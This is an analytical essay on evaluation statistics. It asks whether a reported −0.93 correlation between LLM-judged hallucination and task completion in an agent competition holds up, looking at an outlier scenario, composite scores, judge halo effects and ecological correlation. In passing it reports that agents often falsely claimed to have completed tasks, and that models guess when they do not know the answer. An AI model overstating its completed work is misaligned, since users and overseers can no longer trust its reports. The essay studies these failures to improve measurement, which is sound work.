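A common precaution against outliers is to correlate ranks instead of raw values, using Spearman's coefficient. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* shows in a simulation that moving one outlier further away inflates Pearson's r but doesn't change Spearman's coefficient. Using ranks helps little here, because Spearman's coefficient is −0.68 with Q201 and −0.94 without it. Q201 has the lowest H, which should go with the highest M, but its M is the lowest or nearly the lowest.

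The composite makes Q201 look much less unusual than it is. Subtracting H from M changes the slope of the fitted line but leaves each point exactly as far above or below it. The scores, however, spread out almost twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 0.558 for C against 0.302 for M, so the same distance from the line is smaller relative to the spread. H therefore accounts for 87% of the variation in C and only 56% of the variation in M, even though its prediction errors are exactly the same for both.

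Patel and colleagues noticed Q201 and called it a "distinct failure mode", in which the system declines to act rather than making up an answer. Their failure annotations from the competition give this some support, since "Inaction" is the fourth most common label, with 1,089 of 36,884 annotations. Q201 may also depend on a different tool from the other three forecasting questions. Patel and colleagues' original benchmark has one tool that lists the available kinds of analysis and another that lists forecasting models. If the first was broken or missing during the hidden phase, every agent would have been stuck at the same point.

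A fault in the scoring or logging could also produce this row of zeros. If the judge's reply never arrived, or the scoring program couldn't read it, the program might record "false" for every sub-metric. The zero for hallucination would then reflect a missing judgment and wouldn't show whether the agents had hallucinated.

There are several reasons to think this. The 35 runs came from many submissions, each with its own planning prompt or code for carrying out the plan, so it would be surprising if they all failed identically. A clear refusal should also earn the clarity mark at least occasionally. In every other scenario, including those where no agent completed the task, some runs earned marks for clarity and tool-call order.

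The agents also did well on similar questions. They completed 79% of runs on Q203, which asks whether the system supports any forecasting models, and 81% and 74% on two questions about particular models. In the original benchmark, a later 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 20 of 23 questions of this kind. Elsewhere in the competition paper, Patel and colleagues describe Q201 as the easiest scenario because the agents sent only about 20,000 tokens (pieces of text) to the model per run. So the agents evidently ran on Q201, whatever happened to their answers.

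The competition had at least one other scoring fault. One component of the ranking formula had a nominal weight of 10% but almost no effect, because it was on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others went up to 100. Patel and colleagues say an audit of the scoring code would have caught this before they published the results.

A fault seems more likely from the marks alone, but they aren't enough to decide, because individual runs elsewhere also get six zeros. One is in the sample submission, where the organisers call it "complete task breakdown" rather than a refusal. Reading the agents' final answers to Q201 next to the judge's replies would show which explanation is right. The zeros are an error if the answers contain sensible lists of analysis types, and a real failure if the agents stopped or returned nothing.

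The other 21 scenarios fall almost exactly on a straight line, so if the Q201 entry is an error, the association is stronger than the organisers reported. If the entry is correct, agents can fail a task completely without hallucinating once, and a developer who watched only the hallucination rate would have thought Q201 was going better than any other scenario.

### The six work-order scenarios

The bottom six rows of the table are all about work orders. Their hallucination rates run from 0.73 to 0.90, while no other scenario goes above 0.52. A separate group like this can produce a strong correlation even if there is no relationship within either group. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* advises reviewers to look for such group differences whenever researchers pool data, and to be wary of correlations published without a scatterplot.

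Dropping the six scenarios shows how much depends on them:

| H compared with M | With Q201 | Without Q201 |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | −0.75 | −0.98 |
| No work-order scenarios | −0.23 | −0.96 |

With Q201 included, the correlation outside work orders is only −0.23. Its 95% interval runs from −0.65 to +0.30, so it could easily be zero. The composite would have hidden this too. H still correlates with C at −0.67 across the same 16 scenarios, but unrelated scores with these spreads would give −0.54.

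With Q201 excluded, dropping the work-order scenarios as well hardly changes the correlation. Across the other 15 scenarios, M falls fairly evenly as the hallucination rate rises, from 0.90 at 9% (Q7) to 0.35 at 52% (Q8). The work-order scenarios lie at the far end of the same pattern, so the correlation doesn't come only from the difference between them and the other scenarios.

Within the group of six, the correlation is only −0.14. We can probably learn little from this about work orders themselves. The agents completed almost none of these tasks, so M can hardly fall further, and small differences between six scenarios can come from chance.

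The same later Llama model also did poorly on work-order questions in the original benchmark, completing only 7 of 36. The difficulty of these questions may therefore explain both the invented records and the failed tasks.

### Why 22 scenarios count as fewer

Fisher's method treats the 22 scenarios as independent, but they come in 11 pairs of similar questions and belong to five categories. In pair 8, for example, the two questions about one machine's events in June 2020 are nearly identical. Their hallucination rates are 0.73 and 0.80, and their M values are 0.11 and 0.12, so the second result adds very little information to the first.

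*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. The questions about a passage count as one observation if their results are identical, and as separate observations if their results are unrelated. Most real cases fall in between.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish put this in a formula called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluations:

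design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

n is the average size of a group, and ρ measures how alike its members are, with 1 meaning identical. The competition's hallucination rates have a ρ of about 0.82 within pairs, so the design effect is 1.82 and the 22 scenarios carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. With the five categories as groups, n is 4.4 and ρ is about 0.84, so the 22 scenarios are equivalent to about 6 independent ones.

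The formula applies to averages rather than correlations, so these counts are only a rough guide to how much the intervals could grow. With 12 independent points, the interval for −0.75 would be −0.93 to −0.31. With 6, it would be −0.97 to +0.16, and one could no longer rule out that hallucination and the other scores are unrelated. The correlation of −0.98 without Q201 is much less sensitive to the number of points. Even with 6, its interval would end at about −0.85. So how much the small sample matters depends largely on what happened in Q201.

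There is no simple correction for this. Cluster-adjusted standard errors are the usual tool, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that they are too small when there are only a few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as a common minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points. More runs of the same questions wouldn't help much, because they would make each scenario's average more precise but still leave only 22 scenarios in 11 pairs.

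A simple alternative is to average each pair and correlate the 11 averages, which gives −0.85 for H with M, with an interval of −0.96 to −0.51. This correlation is stronger than −0.75 mainly because averaging Q201 with Q203, where the agents did well, makes the exception less extreme. Averaging is a reasonable way to avoid counting similar questions twice, but it doesn't deal well with a suspicious scenario.

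We can also use the pairs to check whether the other scores improved when the hallucination rate fell from the development version of a question to the hidden version. In pair 2, both questions are requests for sensor data from Chiller 6, but for different weeks and sensors. The hallucination rate fell from 0.52 to 0.11, and M rose from 0.35 to 0.78. Across the ten pairs that don't include Q201, the changes in H and M have a correlation of −0.95. Including Q201's pair changes the correlation to −0.38.

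This comparison is useful because it uses questions of the same type, so the general difficulty of work orders can't explain the effect. But two pairs account for most of it, and one version of a question can still be harder than the other.

The two phases can also serve as a check on each other. H correlates with M at −0.98 on the 11 development scenarios and at −0.61 on the hidden ones (−0.99 without Q201). The hidden questions closely resemble the development questions, so this is closer to repeating an experiment with slightly different materials than to testing the pattern on new tasks.

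### What to report instead of −0.93

It would be fairer to say that hallucination in the competition correlates with the mean of the other five scores at −0.75, or at −0.98 without Q201, a scenario whose marks may be faulty. Both figures should appear together, since choosing one means deciding whether Q201's marks are faulty. Either way, the association is strong and doesn't depend on hallucination being part of the score. The −0.93 falls between the two figures only by coincidence. It combines a real relationship, a formula that would have produced −0.70 from unrelated scores, and an exception, Q201, that the formula made harder to see.

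The same recalculation works for any benchmark that publishes its sub-metrics. A reader can remove the hallucination rate from the composite, correlate it with what remains, and repeat the calculation leaving out each scenario in turn. If one scenario changes the result as much as Q201 does, it is worth reading its runs before deciding whether to keep it. In the competition's ranking of scenarios by composite score, Q201 scores exactly 0, ahead of seven others, including Q8. Agents completed the task in 22.5% of runs in Q8 and, according to the marks, in none of the runs in Q201.

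## Checking whether one judge produced both scores

In the competition, an LLM judge marked every run for both task completion and hallucination. If the judge misreads a run, it can get both marks wrong together, and they will then agree more closely than they should given the agent's behaviour. Taking hallucination out of the composite score doesn't fix this, because both marks can still contain the judge's errors.

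### Two ways a judge can link the scores

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression makes separate scores more alike. Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. An LLM judge that reads a run with a wrong final answer may mark claims as unsupported that it would have accepted in a successful run. It may also miss an invented detail when the run ends well.

The competition's correlation uses scenario averages, which reduces the effect of random errors of this kind. Each development scenario has about 244 runs, so overly harsh and overly lenient judgments mostly cancel out.

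A judge that regularly treats failure as a sign of hallucination is a bigger problem. Suppose that agents make something up in 20% of runs on every scenario, whether or not they complete the task. The judge catches all of these, but it also wrongly flags half of the failed runs in which the agent made nothing up. If f is the share of runs that fail, the share that the judge flags is:

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × f = 0.2 + 0.4f

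A scenario with a 20% failure rate then gets a measured hallucination rate of 28%, and one with an 80% failure rate gets 52%. The true hallucination rate is the same in every scenario, yet the correlation between measured hallucination and completion across scenarios is exactly −1, and more runs wouldn't remove it.

The other way is an error in the material the judge works from. AssetOpsBench gives the judge an expected answer for each scenario. In Scenario 511 (which the competition did not use), the agent has to forecast Chiller 9's energy use. The expected answer describes an agent that runs into errors, corrects them, and then fine-tunes a forecasting model. If an agent instead got a good forecast from a ready-made model, a judge that applies the expected answer literally could mark the task as incomplete because the fine-tuning is missing, and then mark a hallucination because the agent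 claimed success without it. This could happen in every run that used a ready-made model, and a second judge with the same expected answer might well repeat the mistake.

### How the AssetOpsBench judge works

Patel and colleagues print the judge's prompt in the first version of the benchmark paper. They instruct the judge to give all six verdicts in a single reply, as a list of true/false values with hallucination last. A language model writes its reply in order, so it has already written the other five verdicts when it reaches hallucination. The judge is not asked for reasoning before the verdicts, only for optional suggestions after them.

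The prompt opens by telling the judge to determine whether the agent accomplished the task. It then lists what to check for each mark:

| Mark | What the prompt tells the judge to check |
|---|---|
| Task completion | The agent took all necessary actions, as in the expected answer |
| Data retrieval accuracy | It used the right machine, sensor and dates, and its results are correct |
| Result verification | The result matches the expected one, and the data were the right data |
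| Agent sequence correct | It called the right specialist agents in the expected order |
| Clarity and justification | The answer is clear and supported, and the reasoning does not contradict the expected answer |
| Hallucinations | The agent fabricated a response, or claimed success although actions were missing |

An agent that misses an action therefore loses the first mark and, if it claims to have finished, also triggers the last one. The competition paper describes hallucination only as fabricated content. If the organisers used this prompt, their label overlaps with failure more than that description suggests.

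False claims of success are not rare in this benchmark. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search 881 runs for kinds of failure missing from an existing list, and it flagged 122 cases of agents overstating what they had completed.

The judge's prompt has fields for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate field for tool results. The judge needs the real sensor reading to tell whether the agent invented one. If the "thinking" field leaves out the tool results, the judge can do little more than compare the final response with the expected answer, which is also how it judges success.

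For the original benchmark, Patel and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta, to judge each run five times. Repetition reduces random variation between replies but doesn't remove a consistent bias. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the models being tested, so it judged its own runs. If it scored those runs too generously, its completion rate would go up and its hallucination rate down, which would add to a correlation across models. This bias can't explain differences between the competition's scenarios, because every team there used the same older Llama model.

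The competition paper doesn't name its judge or print a prompt. But Patel and colleagues cite the benchmark paper for the six marks, which have the same names in both papers, so the prompt was probably the same or similar.

### What people checked

Patel and colleagues compared the judge with domain experts on 40 tasks. Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the experts 75% of the time (kappa 0.55), and GPT-4.1 agreed 69% of the time (kappa 0.44). These figures pool all six marks. The experts gave 240 answers, one for each mark on each task, so we probably can't tell from the data how often two experts would agree.

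An agreement rate of 75% means about 60 disagreements among the 240 answers, but the pooled rate doesn't show how many of them were about hallucination. The number could be anywhere from zero, meaning the judge matched the experts perfectly on that mark, to 40, meaning it disagreed with them every time.

A later version of the paper reports separate kappas for task completion, data retrieval and result verification, ranging from 0.62 to 0.79. It doesn't report one for hallucination, so the hallucination mark has no published validation of its own, although the −0.93 correlation depends on it more than on any other mark. If these results come from the same 240 answers, the three remaining marks, including hallucination, probably had lower kappas, because the pooled kappa was only 0.55.

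Even a separate figure from 40 tasks would be imprecise. If the judge and the experts agreed on 30 of 40, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate would run from about 60% to 86%. Agreement with experts is also a weak test for a halo effect. The experts used the judge's criteria and filled in all six answers on one form, so a bad overall impression could have affected their marks too.

The competition's organisers, Patel and colleagues, used 56 runs to test whether its judge favoured long or complicated ones. Successful runs used fewer tokens (r ≈ −0.39) and took fewer steps (r ≈ −0.36), and the organisers concluded that the judge is robust. The test doesn't address halo, because it doesn't compare one mark with another. It also doesn't rule out a preference for long runs, because hard questions probably lead to both long runs and failures, which could hide that preference. A better test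 would show the judge a short and a long version of the same run.

### How strong halo is in LLM judges

The most direct evidence comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese school essays on five skills, giving all five scores in one reply. Good essays tend to do well on every skill, so correlated scores alone would not be evidence of halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's harshness and the skill's difficulty, then correlated the prediction errors. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, the judge's overall impression of the essay may be responsible.

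The correlations averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.16, near the bottom, which is mildly reassuring for AssetOpsBench.

Sunkavalli had registered a comparison with human raters in advance. It used human scores for a different set of essays, in English, and the LLM judges came out at or above the human range. When the judges later scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the result reversed:

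| | Two human raters | LLM judges, median | LLM judges, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 |

No LLM judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human in either set. But the measure is unstable, since the same human raters had halo values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model was fitted to human scores alone. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved, so it is unclear whether replacing the LLM judge with a person would reduce halo.

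The measure would also miss an impression that all the judges share, because the model would count it as part of the essay's quality. If judges all tend to treat failure as a sign of hallucination, that tendency could go undetected for the same reason.

Sunkavalli also tried to reduce the halo by having six of the cheaper judges score each skill in a separate call. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a smaller halo. At least part of the halo therefore comes from asking for all the scores at once, as the AssetOpsBench prompt does.

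Separate calls don't make the verdicts independent, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three LLM judges on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels. Its main conclusions about accuracy and shared errors were the same whether the judges marked each rubric (a list of marking criteria) one criterion at a time or all at once. This doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result, since a judge can make the same number of mistakes either way, but its mistakes on different criteria can be more correlated when it marks them together.

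Rao and Callison-Burch also compared the LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that picks from a fixed set of answers without writing text. On the judgments that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated those errors. Some of the shared errors may reflect debatable human labels, but a second judge from another company is clearly less independent than it seems.

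The design effect from the previous section gives a rough idea of what a panel of judges is worth. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to this many independent judges:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

With a ρ of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two. Adding more would never get the panel past 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

These results don't provide a correction for the competition's −0.93. The essay judges gave graded scores, while the AssetOpsBench judge sees the expected answer and gives yes/no marks. Seeing the answer makes failure easier to spot, and may make failure more likely to influence the other marks.

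The competition's judge can give the same run different marks across its six criteria. In the sample submission, one run passed on task completion but failed on data retrieval. Another failed on completion, retrieval and verification but passed on sequence and clarity. A halo effect, in which one overall impression shapes every mark, therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole correlation. The rule that a false claim of success counts as a hallucination is a more serious concern, because it links the two marks even when the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

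Trajel comes closest to using two different raters, because people probably supplied its hallucination labels. The correlation between hallucination and completion was still −0.79, but those people also saw how each run ended.

### Scoring success and hallucination separately

A program can score success without reading the agent's account of what it did. If the task is to create a work order, the program can check whether the database changes made during the run match a list of expected changes. The run fails if any expected change is missing or any other change appears, so an agent that only claims to have created the work order fails.

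Most of the competition's questions ask for information rather than a change, but a program could still check many of the answers:

| Question | What a program could check |
|---|---|
| Q8: download a week of cooling-load data for Chiller 6 | The file has the right sensor, the right dates and the right number of readings |
| Q400: get one machine's work orders for 2017 | The order numbers match those in the database |
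| Q424: group repair orders into bundles | Every order exists, and each bundle has at least two orders within two weeks |
| Q204: is a particular forecasting model supported? | The answer is yes |

Questions about which sensors can detect which failures are harder. The benchmark's own tool for these questions relies on a language model, so experts would first have to agree on a list of acceptable answers.

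A second score is useful only if it measures success. The competition's ranking formula included a "semantic" matching score called t-match. Its rank correlation with the public score, the share of tasks the judge marked as complete, was −0.01 in the planning track (20 entries) and −0.22 in the execution track (13 entries). With so few entries, many of them tied, these correlations are weak evidence about which score was wrong. But nobody could use t-match to confirm the judge's completion marks.

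A separate judge should score hallucination. It should see the agent's claims and the tool results, but not the expected answer or the success score. It should check one claim at a time and ignore whether the agent finished the task. This limits how much the outcome can influence the judge, although an error message in the tool results may still reveal the outcome. People should then check a sample of the judge's verdicts, with enough flagged and unflagged runs to estimate how often it flags accurate claims and how often it misses hallucinations.

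With both new scores in hand, the correlation can be calculated on the same runs in four ways:

| Success from | Hallucination from | What could still link the scores artificially |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | The same reply | Halo, the judge's habits, the prompt and the expected answer |
| Original judge | A different reply about the same run | The judge's habits, the prompt and the expected answer |
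| Program | Original judge | Failure influencing the hallucination mark |
| Program | Separate judge | Signs of failure that the separate judge can still see |

The second row may require no new judge calls, because the original benchmark ran its judge five times on each run. If those replies still exist, someone could take the completion score from one reply and the hallucination score from another. This comparison works best on individual runs, since scenario averages already cancel most of the random error.

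Replacing only the success score, as in the third row, isn't enough. In the invented example with a correlation of −1, the judge scored success perfectly, and the hallucination mark was the only problem.

A less reliable judge also weakens correlations, so a weaker correlation in the last row would not prove that the original judge was at fault. If the true correlation is −0.80 and the new hallucination score has a reliability of 0.6 (where 1 means no random error), the expected correlation is −0.80 × √0.6, or about −0.62. Scoring some runs twice gives an estimate of the reliability, but it is probably too high because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If the correlation drops by much more than the new score's unreliability would explain, the original judge or its prompt was probably responsible for part of the original correlation.

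The program would also help with Q201, the scenario in which every mark is zero. It would score the agents' answers directly, so a missing or unreadable reply from the judge could no longer be recorded as 35 failures.

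## Choosing what to compare: scenarios, runs or models

Even when success and hallucination are scored separately and reliably, the meaning of their correlation depends on what each data point represents. In the competition's correlation of −0.93, each point is one scenario's average over all the agents that attempted it. The correlation therefore shows that agents hallucinate more on the scenarios where they do worse. Readers can easily mistake this for a claim about runs or models.

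| Each data point is | What a negative correlation with completion means | One possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario | Agents hallucinate more on scenarios that they complete less often | Hard questions with patchy data cause both |
| A run of one scenario | The attempts that hallucinate are the ones that fail | A made-up sensor name sends the later steps off course |
| A model | Models that hallucinate more complete fewer tasks | Better training improves both |

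Hallucination can correlate with failure across scenarios, runs or models, and any one of these correlations can exist without the others. Even if agents hallucinate more on hard scenarios, the runs that hallucinate could succeed more often than other runs of the same scenario. For example, if a list of sensors comes back empty, an agent that makes up a plausible sensor name will sometimes guess right, while an agent that stops will always fail. A cautious model could also hallucinate less than a bold one on every scenario and still complete fewer tasks.

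### Robinson's census figures

Sociologists had the same problem with census data. They often had only percentages for whole areas, and used them to draw conclusions about the people who lived there. In 1950, Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, tested this practice on the 1930 US census. An ecological correlation is a correlation between group averages or percentages. Robinson compared it with the correlation across individuals aged 10 and over:

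| Correlation with being illiterate | Nine regions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

For people born abroad, the correlation with illiteracy even changes sign between individuals and regions. Immigrants were more likely than other Americans to be illiterate, but the regions with the most immigrants tended to have low illiteracy. Someone who applied the regional correlation of −0.619 to individuals would wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than other Americans.

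This can happen because a region's percentages give the size of each group but not how far the groups overlap. The competition's table also leaves out the overlap. In Q8, the request for a week of Chiller 6 data, agents hallucinated in about 127 of 244 runs and completed the task in about 55. The published shares would be the same in two opposite cases. If all 55 completed runs contained a hallucination, the success rate was 43% for runs with a hallucination and zero for clean runs. If none of the 55 contained one, the success rate was 47% for clean runs and zero for runs with a hallucination.

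Robinson also showed that ecological correlations usually get stronger as the groups get larger, as they do from states to regions. Similarly, if we average the competition's 22 scenarios into their five subject categories, the correlation between hallucination and completion strengthens from −0.82 to −0.95, although the agents are the same.

Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot stand in for individual ones. According to Harvard Medical School, later researchers accepted his calculations but thought the field had gone on to put too much weight on individual data. Some causes exist only at the group level. A state's school segregation laws apply to everyone in it, just as a missing tool affects every run of a scenario. Comparing scenarios might reveal the missing tool, which comparing runs of the same scenario never would.

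### An example with no link between runs

Suppose that agents attempt each of four scenarios 100 times. Within each scenario, hallucinating makes no difference to whether a run succeeds:

| Scenario | Hallucinated runs | Of these, completed | Clean runs | Of these, completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| B | 30 | 24 | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| C | 60 | 24 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
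| D | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All | 180 | 65 | 220 | 155 | 55% |

In scenario B, for instance, 80% of hallucinated runs and 80% of clean runs succeed. Yet the four hallucination rates and the four completion rates correlate at −0.99. A developer who stopped every run at its first hallucination would not improve accuracy, because the stopped runs would have been as likely to succeed as the others.

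Pooling all 400 runs doesn't solve the problem. The correlation is then −0.34, with hallucinated runs succeeding 36% of the time and clean runs 70%. It comes entirely from the mix of scenarios, since most hallucinated runs are attempts at C and D.

Robinson gives an equation that connects the three correlations. Rearranged, it is:

r(all runs) = η_x · η_y · r(between) + √(1 − η_x²) · √(1 − η_y²) · r(within)

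Here r(between) is the correlation of scenario averages, weighted by the number of runs, and r(within) is the correlation among runs of the same scenario. The share of the variance in hallucination that lies between scenarios is η_x², and the share for completion is η_y². In the example, these shares are 0.29 and 0.41, r(between) is −0.99, and r(within) is 0, so the equation gives √0.29 × √0.41 × (−0.99), or about −0.34.

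We can do the same calculation for the competition's 11 development scenarios, since every mark is yes or no and the table gives the number of runs. Only about 27% of the variance in hallucination and 41% of the variance in completion lies between scenarios. The rest is between runs of the same scenario, and we can't tell from the published averages how hallucination and completion are related across those runs.

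| Competition, development scenarios | Correlation of hallucination with completion |
|---|---|
| Scenario averages | −0.98 |
| All runs pooled, if no completed run contained a hallucination | −0.77 |
| All runs pooled, if the two were unrelated within each scenario | −0.32 |
| All runs pooled, if as many completed runs as possible contained one | 0.00 |

So the same averages are compatible with either a strong link between hallucination and failure across runs or no link. The true figure is probably towards the strong end, because hallucinated runs almost always failed in Trajel, the smaller set of runs with human labels. But Trajel's hallucination label overlaps more with failure, and its run-level figures pool 42 questions and six models, so they also mix differences between runs with differences between questions and models.

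### Separating the levels

The simplest method is to subtract each scenario's averages from its runs before calculating the correlation. In scenario B, the averages are 0.30 for hallucination and 0.80 for completion. A run that hallucinated and still completed the task has a 1 for both, which becomes 0.70 and 0.20. Doing this for every run removes the differences between scenario averages, and the correlation in the example becomes 0, as it should be.

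Scenarios that no agent ever completed should be left out, because they have no successful runs to compare with the failures and their hallucination marks would only dilute the correlation. In the competition, this removes six of the 22 scenarios: Q201 and five of the six work-order scenarios. The remaining work-order scenario, Q400, has two completed runs out of 243. The scenarios with the most hallucination, which contribute so much to the −0.93, therefore provide almost no evidence about whether hallucinating runs are the ones that fail.

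Subtracting scenario averages still leaves differences between agents. Suppose that a strong agent and a weak agent each attempt one scenario 100 times, and that hallucination has no effect on whether either agent completes a run. The strong agent hallucinates in 10% of its runs and completes 90%, while the weak agent hallucinates in 50% and completes 50%. Across all 200 runs, 57% of hallucinated runs succeed, compared with 76% of clean runs, because the weak agent produced most of the hallucinations.

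A regression with scenario and agent effects deals with both problems:

completion = scenario effect + agent effect + β · hallucination + error

The scenario effect accounts for how hard the scenario is, and the agent effect for how good the agent is. β is the remaining difference in completion rate between runs with and without a hallucination. A β of −0.30 would mean runs with a hallucination succeed 30 percentage points less often than clean runs, for comparable scenarios and agents. Because completion is a yes/no outcome, analysts often prefer a logistic version of this model, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

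The other two claims need their own coefficients, which come from regressing average completion on average hallucination, across scenarios for one and across agents for the other. In the four-scenario example, scenarios with a hallucination rate 10 points higher have a completion rate about 12 points lower, but β is 0. With both figures reported, a reader can see that the scenario pattern is real but doesn't help identify bad runs.

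Comparing individual runs requires more accurate scores than comparing scenario averages, because random halo errors, in which a judge's overall impression of a run affects both of its scores, no longer average out. If one judge gives both scores in the same reply, β could mostly reflect these errors, so having a program score completion and a separate judge score hallucination is especially important here.

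### What the competition would have to release

The published averages are not enough for any of this. The smallest useful dataset would have one row per run, with:

- the scenario, phase and track
- an identifier for the submission, and another for the team
- the six marks, kept together for that run
- the judge's original reply, so that a missing reply does not pass for a row of zeros

Patel and colleagues announce the release of the scenarios and scoring traces. If the traces link all six marks to a submission, anyone could estimate β for the competition without rerunning any agents.

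The team identifier matters because two teams each finished 31 submissions in a single track. Successive versions of one team's code probably fail in similar ways, so treating them as independent agents would overstate the precision of the result. Usernames can't replace the team identifier, because more than half of the registered teams listed several usernames and four of the 11 ranked teams used different accounts for the two tracks.

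The paper gives run-level marks for one sample submission. Both runs with hallucinations failed, and eight of the nine runs without them succeeded. But the submission has only one run per scenario, so we can't tell whether those two runs failed because of the hallucinations or because their scenarios were hard.

Most submissions in the full data probably also have one run per scenario. The regression would still work, but β would reflect both bad luck in a particular run and an agent being poorly suited to a particular question. To separate them, the organisers would have to run some submissions several times on the same scenarios. Trajel has a similar limit. It has 225 runs for 252 possible combinations of model and question, and only 43 of the runs with complete marks succeeded, so an estimate of β would be rough.

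No release could settle the claim about models, since every team used the same one.

### Do more capable models hallucinate less?

The best evidence across many models comes from question answering, where a model answers from memory without tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The instructions told the models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorted the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), which gives two separate scores:

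accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so it leaves out the questions that the model got right, while the competition's rate is a share of all runs. The two rates can rank models differently, so the table below shows both. The table includes two models from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which reports their results on SimpleQA, another test of short factual questions.

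| Model (question answering only) | Test | Right | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | AA-Omniscience, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | AA-Omniscience, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | AA-Omniscience, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | AA-Omniscience, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | AA-Omniscience v1.1, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
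| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA, 2025 | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA, 2025 | 24% | 75% | 99% |

Some of these percentages are calculated from the others. For Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong, or about 57% of the 21% it did not get right.

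Claude Fable 5.2 hallucinates on a far smaller share of all questions than the 2025 models do, but when only the questions each model didn't get right are counted, its rate is higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's. The comparison over time is rough because the newer version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, but a model can clearly know more without being better at admitting ignorance.

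Other models show the same pattern. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models are more accurate but do not reliably have lower hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b had high hallucination rates despite scoring well on a broad capability index that includes some agent tasks. At its release, Gemini 3 Pro had wider factual knowledge than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate was still 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

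The most accurate models usually don't have the lowest hallucination rates. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 first for a low hallucination rate, at 17%. In December, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates, at 4% each, and LFM3-1.7B was next, at 8%. A model that small can't store much knowledge, so it probably gets its low rate by declining to answer. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of 0 would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

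*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing, since a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never scores. The SimpleQA results fit this explanation well. The two models had almost the same accuracy, but o4-mini declined 1% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. OpenAI also points out that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no Māori can say so, whereas one with a little has to judge whether it has enough to answer.

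More capable models give fewer wrong answers overall, largely because they have learned more facts. They are not reliably more likely to abstain when they lack the answer.

It is unclear how far this carries over to agents. An agent can look up what it doesn't know, and its hallucinations often concern tool results rather than facts from memory. But it faces a similar trade-off, since stopping is honest but usually means failing the task.

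### Agent benchmarks with several models

Agent benchmarks offer much less evidence, since few report hallucination and success scores for each model that can vary independently. The 13-model comparison in *MIRAGE-Bench* gave a correlation of −0.98 mainly because both scores came from the same grades. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a current benchmark of 120 legal tasks, has a similar problem. According to Artificial Analysis, it gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. That rule is sensible for legal documents, but it makes any material hallucination a failure by definition.

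Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, tested 18 legal agents on questions about Chinese law. Some are models trained for legal work. The others combine a general model with one of three frameworks, the code that organises its steps. ReAct uses the think, act and observe cycle, Plan-and-Execute writes a plan first, and LawThinker is designed for law and adds a checking stage. The table shows the share of runs with at least one error in planning, memory or tool use, all of which Zhou and colleagues count as hallucinations:

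| Model | LawThinker | Plan-and-Execute | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 64% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86% | 84% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93% | 86% | 82% |

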